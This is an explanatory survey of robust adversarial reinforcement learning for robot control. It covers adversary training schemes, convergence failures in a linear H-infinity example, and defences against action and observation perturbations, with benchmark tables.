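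All these tests took place in simulation. Gu and colleagues built a real pendulum, a 50 cm rod weighing 271 g, with one motor for the agent and another on the same axis for the adversary. They used A3C, an actor-critic method that runs several copies of the task in parallel, and trained the agent for 1,500 episodes in simulation and about 300 on the hardware. For comparison, they trained an ordinary agent with the second motor attached but switched off, so that both agents faced the same friction. They then fixed weights of 20 to 80 g to the end of the rod, the heaviest of which increased the torque from gravity by almost 60%. With no added weight, the two agents did about equally well. As the weight increased, the ordinary agent soon failed, while the agent trained against the adversary kept a much higher average reward.

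### What the adversaries learned to do

On the pendulum, the adversary's pushes depended on how the cart was moving. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

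Gu and colleagues saw something similar on their pendulum, which had to swing up before it could balance. The adversary sometimes pushed in the same direction as the agent. This seemed to help the pendulum up, but it passed the top too fast and fell down the other side. A designer writing the adversary by hand might well have made it always oppose the agent, and so missed this attack.

The hopper's adversary could push only on the foot. While the foot was in the air, the adversary pushed it horizontally against the direction of travel. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed it upward, which reduced the friction. The foot's grip is proportional to the force pressing it down, so an upward push equal to a quarter of that force removes a quarter of the grip. For a foot about to slip, this has the same effect as lowering the friction coefficient from 1 to 0.75. The hopper therefore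 trained on something like a slippery floor, although the friction coefficient in its simulator never changed.

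## Why can adversarial training fail to settle, and what helps?

Pinto and colleagues list more stable training among the benefits of an adversary. Three years later, Zhang, Hu and Başar applied the same alternating scheme to a linear system with one state variable and found that the scheme could destabilize the system (*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

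### Max-min and min-max

An agent that commits to a policy before its adversary can guarantee the max-min return, the best it can get against the most harmful reply. If the adversary commits first, the agent gets the min-max return, which is never lower because the agent can adapt to the adversary's choice. The two returns are equal at a saddle point. In the game of bracing left or right, the max-min return is 0 and the min-max return is 1 if both sides make fixed choices, but both returns are ½ if each side may toss a coin.

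Shapley's theorem guarantees that the maximin and minimax returns are equal when there are finitely many states and actions and the policies may randomise. They are also equal if the return is concave in the agent's parameters and convex in the adversary's, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that when the parameters are neural-network weights, the return is generally neither concave in the agent's nor convex in the adversary's.

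Adding random noise to a network's actions does not solve this, because most noisy policies draw each action from a bell curve around a single value. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an adversary of this kind cannot represent a strong wind equally likely to blow from the north or the south. If the curve is narrow, the agent can cancel the push, and if it is wide, the agent learns that pushes average out.

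Even where a saddle point exists, training may fail to converge to it. Suppose the return is θω, where the agent controls θ and the adversary controls ω. The saddle point is (0, 0). If both follow their gradients simultaneously in steps of 0.1, their squared distance from the saddle point grows by 1% per update. If they take turns updating, they circle it indefinitely.

Training can also stop in the wrong place. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) study the return θ²ω² − θω, which also has its saddle point at (0, 0), with a return of 0. Both players' gradients are zero wherever θω = ½, where the return is −¼. This is the agent's lowest possible return against that ω, so changing θ would raise it, but the zero gradient gives the agent no direction to move. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient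 training ends on the curve θω = ½ whenever it starts with θω above ½. From θ = 1.5 and ω = 1, for example, the pair moves along a circle and stops near θ = 1.78 and ω = 0.28.

### Two failures in one variable

The linear game has none of these false stopping points. Although its cost is neither convex in the agent's parameter nor concave in the adversary's, every point where both gradients vanish is a saddle point. Zhang and colleagues show that training can still fail, because the parameters can leave the region in which the system is stable. Their example is

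x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t

The agent plays u = −Kx and the adversary plays w = −Lx, where x is the state, so each learns one number. The agent's cost per step is x² + u² − γ²w², with the H∞ penalty γ² = 2.0736 (γ = 1.44). Each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If the adversary applies a constant push w, the state settles at −0.41w. The agent then loses (1 + 4.6²)x² = 3.64w² per step, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.07w². The adversary therefore gains 1.57w² per step indefinitely, so its problem has no finite solution.

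For any K that is stable on its own, the same calculation gives

gain = |C|√(Q + K²R_u) / (√R_w (1 − |A − BK|))

The system's coefficients are A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and C = −0.15, and the cost weights are Q = 1, R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. The gain is the H∞ norm divided by γ, and the adversary's problem has a solution only if the gain is below 1.

| Agent's K | Factor per step, no adversary | Gain |
|---|---|---|
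| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| −5.20 (best without an adversary) | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| −5.50 (saddle point) | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| −6.0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 |

Without an adversary, every K between −8.22 and −3.78 is stable. Only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 have a gain below 1. The saddle point does not have the lowest gain, because the agent also has to limit its effort.

Zhang and colleagues fixed K at −4.6 and trained the adversary from L = 0. For a starting state of 1, the agent's cost is 37 at L = 0, 51 at L = 1 and 103 at L = 2, and it grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, where the system becomes unstable. Training moved L straight to that value. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients and a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so neither sampling noise nor overly large steps can explain the failure.

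When training started from K = −6.6, where the gain is below 1, the adversary converged to its best reply, L = −2.56. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the agent, and this time the agent made the system unstable. The costs below, again for a starting state of 1, show why.

| Agent's K | Cost against the frozen adversary | Factor per step if the adversary disappears |
|---|---|---|
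| −6.6 | 54.1 | −0.27 |
| −5.5 | 18.1 | 0.23 |
| −4.0 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| −3.5 | −0.8 | 1.13 |
| −3.0 | −53.7 | 1.35 |

The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of 13.6x² at every step, whether or not its pushes do any harm, and this penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost. At K = −3 the agent's own cost is only 10x², so its net cost is −3.6x² per step and it benefits from keeping the state large. Its total net cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. The pushes were meant to worsen the overshoot at K = −6.6, but at K = −3 the agent depends on them to keep the state from growing by 35% per step.

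RARL's adversary isn't penalized for pushing, so an agent trained with RARL cannot benefit in this way. It can still come to depend on the pushes, like Vinitsky and colleagues' robot leaning into the wind. The failure from K = −4.6 carries over more directly, because it requires only an adversary too strong for the agent's initial policy. In robot simulations, a fall usually ends the episode, so the cost stays finite and the failure appears as an agent that keeps falling and learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues could well see more reliable training with milder adversaries.

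### A procedure that provably converges

Zhang and colleagues avoid both failures with a double loop:

1. Start from a K whose gain is below 1.
2. Hold K fixed and train L, starting from zero, until it reaches the best reply.
3. Move K one small step in the direction that lowers the cost against that reply.
4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary finds a new best reply after every step, so the agent can no longer exploit a fixed opponent. The adversary could always choose L = 0, which applies no disturbance, so the agent's worst-case cost is at least its cost without a disturbance.

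The step in K must also be small enough. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on its size and prove that within this limit the gain stays below 1 after every update. They also prove that K converges to the saddle point at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of updates to K, so reducing the error to a tenth may take ten times as many updates. K converges much faster in the example, going from −6.6 to −5.78, −5.52 and −5.50 with the largest step allowed at each update.

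Morimoto and Doya started from a controller that already kept their linear pendulum upright, but the example of K = −4.6 shows that a stable start may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the controller's H∞ norm before adversarial training begins. They measure the norm at K + ε and K − ε for a small ε, estimate the slope from the difference, and adjust K in the direction that reduces the norm. With their step size of 0.007, K moves from −4.6 to −4.95 in about 55 steps, which brings the norm below 1. From there, training converged even when the agent and the adversary alternated single updates. There is no proof that this procedure always brings the norm below 1.

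In this example, a designer could start from the best ordinary controller, K = −5.20, whose gain is 0.86. That would not work at every attenuation level. If R_w were 1.2, the ordinary controller's gain would be 1.13, even though the game would still have a solution.

The guarantee covers only the double loop. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that alternating single updates and updating both sides simultaneously also worked well from a robust start. But some schedules that gave the adversary several updates per turn failed even then, and the researchers have no theory of which schedules work.

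NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2020 and published its reviews. One reviewer raised a more basic objection, asking why a designer who knows the system's matrices should train an adversary when classical robust control can compute the policy directly. A designer without a model can estimate the gradients and the norm from data, but another reviewer noted that a faster version of the algorithm does need a model.

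In a 2021 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues proved that, for linear games of fixed length, a version using only sampled trajectories converges with a finite amount of data. Cui and colleagues proved that another double-loop method for linear systems converges from any admissible start and tolerates errors made during learning. None of these proofs covers neural networks. The 2021 paper cites a proof that, in general, first-order methods cannot efficiently solve constrained games that are not convex-concave.

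### Remedies for neural networks

Researchers who train deep networks have changed almost every part of the scheme, with much weaker guarantees.

| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary population | the number of adversaries | nothing about convergence |
| Langevin sampling | adds noise to both sides' updates | in games with two parameters, it tends to move away from false stopping points |
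| Stackelberg training | the agent anticipates the adversary's reply, and the adversary avoids impossible tasks | local convergence, for sufficiently smooth games |
| Dissipation constraint | penalises both sides for destabilising the system | a bound on the gain, if a suitable energy function exists |
| Rationality curriculum | how consistently the adversary picks its best push | what the equilibrium looks like, not that training reaches it |
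| Risk sensitivity and critic consistency | the adversary's reward and the critics' training | nothing about convergence |

**Populations.** Vinitsky and colleagues trained the agent against several adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. In the earlier example where the agent and a single adversary keep switching sides, two adversaries pushing from opposite directions would teach the agent to do nothing, which is its best policy. The objective doesn't require the adversaries to differ, so Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy gradients to make them differ.

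They tested the agents after changing the friction on separate parts of the robot's body. Each figure is the average return over ten seeds.

| Adversaries in training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| 1 | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| 3 | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| 5 | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |

The population helped greatly on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Agents trained with three adversaries also did well against adversaries from other training runs, while agents trained with one did not. On Hopper, performance peaked at about three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues held total simulation constant, so each additional adversary left less training for the others. They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. Several adversaries may approximate the random mixture that a single network can't represent, or a larger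 population may be more likely to include a strong adversary.

Kamalaruban and colleagues train with Langevin sampling, adding random noise to the weights at every update and reducing it as training goes on. In theory, this samples from a distribution over policies, which could include the mixtures that a saddle point may require. In practice, the algorithm returns one final policy for each side, and they present it as a more stable way to train, not as a better kind of solution.

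They tested it on eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, using an adversary that contributed 10% of every action. When they changed the robots' masses, the method outperformed two standard ways of training the same game, and it succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where earlier training had failed. But they tried 24 exploration settings for their own method and only six for each of the other two, then kept the best, so some of the advantage may come from the larger search. Training with the same noise but no adversary also gave competitive results, which suggests that the noise accounts for much of the improvement.

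**Stackelberg training.** In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower replies. Huang and colleagues argue that this fits robust learning better than simultaneous moves, because a designer chooses a policy before it meets the real world. If θ stands for the agent's weights, ψ for the adversary's and f for the agent's return, the leader follows the slope

∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂f/∂ψ)

The second term accounts for how the adversary will react. In a zero-sum game, this term is zero once the adversary has found its best reply, because small changes in ψ no longer affect f. The double loop for linear systems is therefore a Stackelberg method, even though it uses the ordinary gradient.

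The term matters for Huang and colleagues because their game is not zero-sum. Their adversary maximises

α × (−agent's return) + (1 − α) × (best return that any agent could achieve)

and a third network, trained on the same task, estimates the best achievable return. Suppose a traffic situation is impossible, so that every agent scores 0. In another the agent scores 2 where 10 is possible, and in a third it scores 9 where 10 is possible. With α = 1, the adversary chooses the impossible situation. With α = ½ it chooses the one where the agent falls short by 8, which gives the agent something to learn.

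Huang and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated motorway merge. Within about 20 iterations, a zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane before the agent could enter it, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and then move over to the far lane. On a lunar-landing task with delayed controls, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but the agent became too cautious at 0.6 and was not robust at 0.

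To separate the effect of the leader's gradient from that of the new objective, they also trained the game with α = ½ by ordinary alternating updates. Training with the leader's gradient was steadier and varied less between runs. But it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. The training curves include only the agent's iterations, not the simulation used to train the third network.

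**A dissipation constraint.** Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, return to H∞ theory. They look for a function F of the state that behaves like stored energy and satisfies, on average,

F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½(γ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

If such an F exists, γ bounds how much the disturbance can affect the reward signal. Zhai and colleagues train a network to represent F, and they penalise both the agent and the adversary for violating the inequality.

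The theorem does not carry over to the trained system, so the constraint is better understood as a penalty inspired by the theory. H∞ control keeps an error small, but here the reward replaces the error. With no disturbance, F would have to fall by half the size of the reward at every step. Since F cannot drop below zero, a robot that keeps earning reward for running must eventually violate the inequality. The theorem also requires that F never be negative, but Zhai and colleagues train it to match the advantage, which averages zero under the agent's own policy and is therefore often negative.

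The constraint still helped in their tests. They multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, which gave 100 combinations, and counted those in which the agent failed in fewer than 2% of episodes. On Hopper the count was 15 with no adversary, 20 with RARL and 38 with the constraint. On the other three tasks the constraint beat RARL by only four or five combinations. As they raised the adversary's maximum force, RARL's performance collapsed on the single and double pendulums, while the constrained version held up. Performance hardly changed on HalfCheetah, and it fluctuated on Hopper with both methods.

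Zhai and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter with the controller they had trained in simulation. Their controller tracked pitch and roll more accurately than a conventional controller, but yaw less accurately. They did not fly a controller trained with RARL, so the flights cannot show what the constraint contributed.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that pushes at random and gradually make it more rational. The adversary chooses each push with probability proportional to exp(−J/T), where J is the agent's expected return after that push and T is a temperature. If one push leads to a return of 4 and another to 6, the adversary picks the more harmful one 55% of the time at T = 10, 88% at T = 1 and almost always at T = 0.1.

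The algorithm lowers the temperature as far as it can while keeping the agent's expected return above a set threshold. Reddi and colleagues compared it with other methods on 15 simulated control problems, using ten seeds. The table shows percentage changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), the underlying algorithm, trained without an adversary. "Under attack" means the agent faced a new adversary trained after the agent's policy was frozen. "Changed physics" means the agent faced different masses, friction and similar properties, with no adversary.

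| Method | Under attack | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Preset schedule of rising force | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adaptive schedule of rising force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Adaptive schedule of rising rationality | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both methods adapt to the agent's progress in the same way, but one limits the strength of the adversary's disturbances and the other limits how well the adversary chooses them. The large gap between their results suggests that starting with an easy opponent is not enough. A random but strong adversary may expose the agent to large disturbances from the beginning without always driving it into the same failure.

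Wu and colleagues build on this curriculum by giving the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the agent's reward and R(s) rises as the robot approaches failure, for example as its torso drops below a set height. If a push lowered the agent's reward by 1 but raised R by 1.5, the adversary would lose 0.5, so it learns to push less when the robot is about to fall. On a walking task, agents learned better this way than with an adversary that pushed harder in risky states. However, the game is no longer zero-sum, so even a perfect solution would not guarantee a minimum return.

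Wu and colleagues' other change is to penalize disagreement between SAC's two critics. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimation, but under attack the critics can disagree widely, and the lower estimate may be far too pessimistic. The penalty seems too small to matter at their recommended weight of 10⁻⁴. If the critics estimate 100 and 80 and the target is 90, the ordinary error pulls on each estimate nearly two million times as strongly as the penalty does. On the walking task, the average robustness score was 214 with no penalty, 216 at a weight of 10⁻², 205 at 10⁻³, 264 at 10⁻⁴ and 239 at 10⁻⁵, with standard deviations of around 50. This irregular pattern looks more like variation between seeds than an effect of the penalty.

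Wu and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on four tasks, with five seeds each, and tested every agent against a newly trained adversary.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| Langevin sampling | 233 | 135 | 227 | 238 |
| Rationality curriculum | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

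Their method has the highest average on every task, but the margins are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Walker-Run it leads the rationality curriculum by 46 points, with a standard error of about 30. On Hopper-Stand both methods have standard deviations about as large as their averages. The rationality curriculum clearly beats plain RARL on only one of the four tasks, and Langevin sampling does worse than RARL on all of them. In both this comparison and that of Reddi and colleagues, the people who ran the comparison had proposed the method that did best.

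## What may the adversary change, and how does that alter the problem?

RARL's adversary pushes on the agent's body, but an adversary could instead corrupt the agent's commands, its sensor readings or the rewards it learns from. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Depending on the target, a robust policy may need to randomize its actions or have a memory.

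### Taking over an action, or blending into it

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two adversaries that interfere with the agent's actions. In the takeover version, the robot carries out the agent's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α. In the blending version, it always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αb. The paper compares takeover to a sudden push, and blending to a constant force such as the weight of an extra load.

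Takeover is the easier game to solve, because only one side acts at any moment. The robust Bellman equation splits into two parts:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) ] + α min over b of [ r(s, b) + β Σ p(s′ | s, b)V(s′) ]

The agent's best action a does not depend on the adversary's action b, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. Possible later takeovers affect the agent's choice only through the value function V.

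Suppose a robot can walk along a ledge and earn 1 per step, or along a wide path and earn 0.9. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the ledge is worth 10 and the path 9. Now suppose that at each step, the adversary chooses the robot's action with probability 0.1. On the ledge, it makes the robot step off, which ends the episode with no reward for that step. On the path, it can only make the robot stand still and earn nothing. The ledge is then worth 4.7 and the path 8.1, so the robust agent takes the path.

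Takeover is also a robust MDP. When the agent chooses a, the next state follows (1 − α)p(· | s, a) + αp(· | s, b), and the uncertainty set contains one such distribution for every b the adversary might choose, including random choices. The rewards vary in the same way. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so the set is rectangular. The designer only has to pick α, but the set covers only what the robot's own motors could do, so it cannot include a sideways shove on a joint that has no sideways motor.

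With blending, the most harmful b depends on a. Suppose an episode lasts one step, actions lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is the size of the executed action, |a|. At α = 0.5, the adversary can cancel any fixed action by choosing b = −a, which leaves a reward of 0. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, its average reward is ½ × (1 + b)/2 + ½ × (1 − b)/2 = 0.5 for every b. Under takeover, the agent can guarantee 0.5 without randomizing, by always choosing 1. The table gives the guaranteed reward for three values of α.

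| α | Blending, best fixed action | Blending, 1 or −1 at random | Takeover, fixed action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tessler and colleagues prove the same point with the reward a². The coin toss helps only if the adversary must choose b before seeing the result. A modelling error such as a weak motor acts on whatever command the agent sends, so random commands give no protection against it.

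For takeover with finitely many states, they prove that an alternating procedure converges. The agent finds its best reply to the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards the action with the lowest value. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + βη, which is 0.95 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.5. Their version for neural networks has no such guarantee. It builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which produces deterministic policies. For blending, it therefore cannot find the random policy that the theory may call for. In the one-step example with α = 0.1, a deterministic policy would do only slightly worse than a random one, 0.8 against 0.9.

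They tuned the method on the simulated hopper, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 with five seeds each. They then tested the agents with no adversary, at torso masses not used in training. Takeover worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Blending showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could change the result radically.

With α = 0.1 and no further tuning, both versions beat DDPG on most of the other MuJoCo tasks, often even when nothing disturbed the robot. On InvertedPendulum, however, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper may not suit a pendulum, and that a strong enough adversary makes the pole impossible to balance.

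To find out why undisturbed performance improved, they let the agent collect data without interference and used the adversary only when updating the networks. With blending, most of the improvement remained, so it seems to come from the robust objective, which acts as a regulariser. With takeover, the improvement disappeared unless the adversary also acted during data collection. Takeover still beat the baseline when they removed all other exploration noise, which supports Gu and colleagues' idea that an adversary helps by forcing the agent into unfamiliar states.

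### Worst-case actions without a second policy

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add an error δ of at most ε to each component of the action, but they never train it. They train a second critic whose targets already assume the worst error:

Q_adv(s, a) ← r + β min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

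Here a′ is the action the policy chooses in s′. Each update finds a harmful δ with a few gradient steps, so the method needs no second policy or extra episodes. When the calculations are exact, Q_adv provably converges to the policy's value under the strongest adversary.

The policy follows a weighted average of the gradients from the ordinary critic and the worst-case critic. The two gradients sometimes conflict, because the action with the highest return may be fragile. When they do, Nie and colleagues remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Without this step, the return on Ant under the strongest attack fell from 2,853 to 2,127.

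They tuned ε between 0.1 and 0.3 for each task, on robots whose motor commands range from −1 to 1. The table shows returns over at least ten seeds, first with no disturbance and then under their strongest attack, which uses a new worst-case critic trained against each finished agent.

| Task | TD3 alone | TD3 with random action noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
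| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

The column for random noise provides a comparison that the original RARL experiments lacked. On Ant, Walker2d and Hopper, noise alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement under attack. On HalfCheetah it produced none, though it raised the undisturbed return. Noise helped less with PPO than with TD3. On Walker2d it lowered the return under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 899, while the worst-case critic raised it to 1,936. So worst-case methods do improve on random disturbance in these tests, but often by much less than a comparison with an undisturbed agent suggests.

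The rerun's takeover and blending results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Tessler and colleagues found that their training often improved undisturbed performance, but in the rerun it reduced the return on HalfCheetah by 85%. Tessler and colleagues had compared their agents with DDPG, the older algorithm on which TD3 improves. The researchers who did the rerun also have a rival method, and they used the better of the two versions for each entry.

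### When the agent is misinformed

An adversary that corrupts observations leaves the robot and its motors alone. The agent does the wrong thing because it is wrong about where it is. Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as the state-adversarial MDP. In the true state s, the adversary shows the agent a false state s̃, usually one in which each variable differs from the truth by at most ε. The agent chooses its action from s̃, but the reward and the next state depend on s. A policy π then has the worst-case value

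V(s) = min over s̃ near s, of Σ π(a | s̃) [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions.

The strength of this adversary depends on the policy. A false reading at s does no harm if the policy chooses the same action for every observation within ε of s, but it can produce a very different action if the policy reacts sharply to small differences.

Robustness to sensor errors can conflict with robustness to pushes. For the leaning body, dx/dt = x + u, the ordinary controller has a gain of 2.41 and the H∞ controller designed for γ = 1.1 has a gain of 12. If an adversary adds an error to the measured lean that switches rapidly between 0.1 and −0.1, the body barely moves, but the ordinary controller applies an unnecessary force of 0.24 and the H∞ controller applies one of 1.2. The high gain that helps the H∞ controller resist modelling errors also amplifies measurement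 errors.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is to choose the false observation s̃, so some deterministic, memoryless attack is as harmful as any other. The agent's problem is harder because, under false observations, there may be no single memoryless policy that gives the highest possible return from every state, as there is in an ordinary MDP.

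Suppose an episode lasts one step, going left earns 1 in state A, going right earns 1 in state B, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. A policy that always goes left guarantees 1 in A and 0 in B, and one that always goes right guarantees the reverse. No policy can guarantee 1 in both, because it would have to go both left and right on the same observation. Choosing by coin toss averages ½ in each state, whereas the best possible in either is 1. No policy is therefore best for both starting states, and the designer has to decide how much each one matters before any policy can be called the best overall.

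Memory can help an agent withstand false observations. Suppose the robot first passes a signpost that shows which way to turn at a later junction, and the two possible signs differ by more than ε, so the adversary cannot disguise one as the other. At the junction, the adversary can make the two cases look alike. A memoryless agent can guarantee only ½ in both cases, while an agent that remembers the sign always turns correctly. Huan Zhang and colleagues later found that recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier steps, can make agents more robust to false observations.

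### Training against false observations

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence that trains the policy to react less to changes in the observed state. It adds a penalty for the largest difference between π(· | s) and π(· | s̃) over all s̃ near s. The penalty is computed separately for each state and doesn't account for the consequences of a changed action, so in its basic form it discourages a change of action on the wide path as much as on the ledge.

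Their 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), takes consequences into account. Like RARL, it trains the agent and an adversary in turns, but this adversary observes s and outputs a false observation s̃ instead of a force. In theory, it can find the strongest attack on the frozen agent. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out that the adversary learns slowly on complex robots, because it has to output as many numbers as there are state variables, and that training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. A later variant, PA-ATLA, reduces the first problem. Its adversary chooses a target action for the agent, and a gradient calculation then finds the false observation that pushes the agent towards that action. For HalfCheetah, the adversary outputs six motor commands instead of 17 state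 variables.

An agent trained this way may still be robust only to the attacks it faced in training. In tests by Andam and colleagues, a HalfCheetah agent trained with the original ATLA had a return of 5,401 when undisturbed, but only 343 under the most harmful of their learned attackers.

### Estimating the worst case from the policy's own bounds

WocaR-RL, which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates the worst case without training an attacker. It first works out which actions a false observation could trigger by passing a range of inputs through the policy network instead of a single input. Suppose one unit of the network computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1 in each. Its output is 1.5 without errors and between 1.2 and 1.8 with them. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds on the action. These bounds are often wider than necessary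 because the calculation can combine errors that no single input could produce.

A separate critic then learns from the target r + β min Q(s′, a′), where the minimum runs over all actions a′ within the bounds at s′. Nie and colleagues use almost the same target, but their adversary may always shift the action by ε, while here the range shrinks as the policy becomes less sensitive.

Andam and colleagues also do without the extra critic. Their method, Advis, reweights the episodes that PPO has already collected according to how much more or less likely an attack would have made them. Suppose an agent chooses between a good action with a return of 10 and a bad one with a return of 0, each half the time. If, according to the bounds, an attack could lower the probability of the good action to 0.3, each recorded good action gets a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and each bad one a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.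 The weighted average return is ½ × 0.6 × 10 + ½ × 1.4 × 0 = 3, compared with 5 without an attack. Training then raises this estimate or reduces the gap between it and the undisturbed return.

Advis accounts for lasting damage by multiplying the weights over several steps, but this also makes the estimate unstable. An episode with ten good actions would get a weight of 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, and one with ten bad actions a weight of 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29, so a few episodes can determine the result. Andam and colleagues limit this instability by using short stretches of each episode, normalising the weights and raising ε gradually during training. The estimate is also only approximate for continuous actions, because Advis calculates the most harmful probability separately for each recorded action, whereas a real attacker must show the agent one false observation before knowing which action the agent will draw.

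Each method was trained for two million steps with three seeds, and every agent was tested against 2,328 learned attackers. The table shows the lowest return any attacker caused. Radial, the best competitor on HalfCheetah, uses similar bounds to make PPO's loss pessimistic one step at a time.

| Task | ε | Advis, undisturbed | Advis, worst attacker | Best other method, worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
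| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4781 | 4111 | 4028 (Radial) |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2600 | 1569 | 1129 (2020 penalty) |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4627 | 2155 | 1624 (PA-ATLA) |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three tasks, although its lead on HalfCheetah was only 2% and the returns on Walker2d varied widely. On Hopper, it had the lowest undisturbed return of the six robust methods, 2,600 against 3,106 to 3,555 for the others. The comparison may also understate how well some other methods perform, because Andam and colleagues tested each idea by itself and removed additions such as the form of the 2020 penalty that WocaR-RL normally includes.

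### Errors that build up over time

A faulty sensor often goes wrong gradually. Glare from a low sun, for example, may blind a car's camera a little more each moment. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attackers whose errors are linked in time. If p_t is the error in the observation at time t, they require

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ e_t, where e_t = e_{t−1} + κ‖p_{t−1}‖

and κ lies between 0 and 1. The error cannot jump at first, but the permitted change grows. With e₁ = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and no error at the start, the error can reach 0.1, then 0.25, then 0.525.

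Linking the errors across steps does not make the attacker more powerful. An attacker with the same overall limit ε and no link between steps can do everything the linked attacker can, so an agent that was safe against all unlinked errors would also be safe against linked ones. The link also stops restricting the attacker once the permitted change between steps exceeds 2ε, because the attacker can then move anywhere within the overall limit. The permitted change never shrinks, so the restriction does not return. The model is useful mainly because it focuses training and testing on a plausible kind of failure.

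Xu and colleagues apply it to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps a robot spends outside a safe zone, below a threshold. Much as WocaR-RL estimates the lowest return, they train a critic to estimate the highest cost that false observations could cause, and they keep this estimate below the threshold. Two further constraints limit how strongly successive rewards correlate and how fast their distribution changes, so that an attacker cannot easily predict rewards from past ones.

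The paper tested a ball and a car on two simulated tasks, circling a zone and running between boundaries, with ten seeds. It doesn't clearly state ε. The table gives the average safety cost under linked attacks.

| Task | No robust training | Trained against a cost-raising attacker | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
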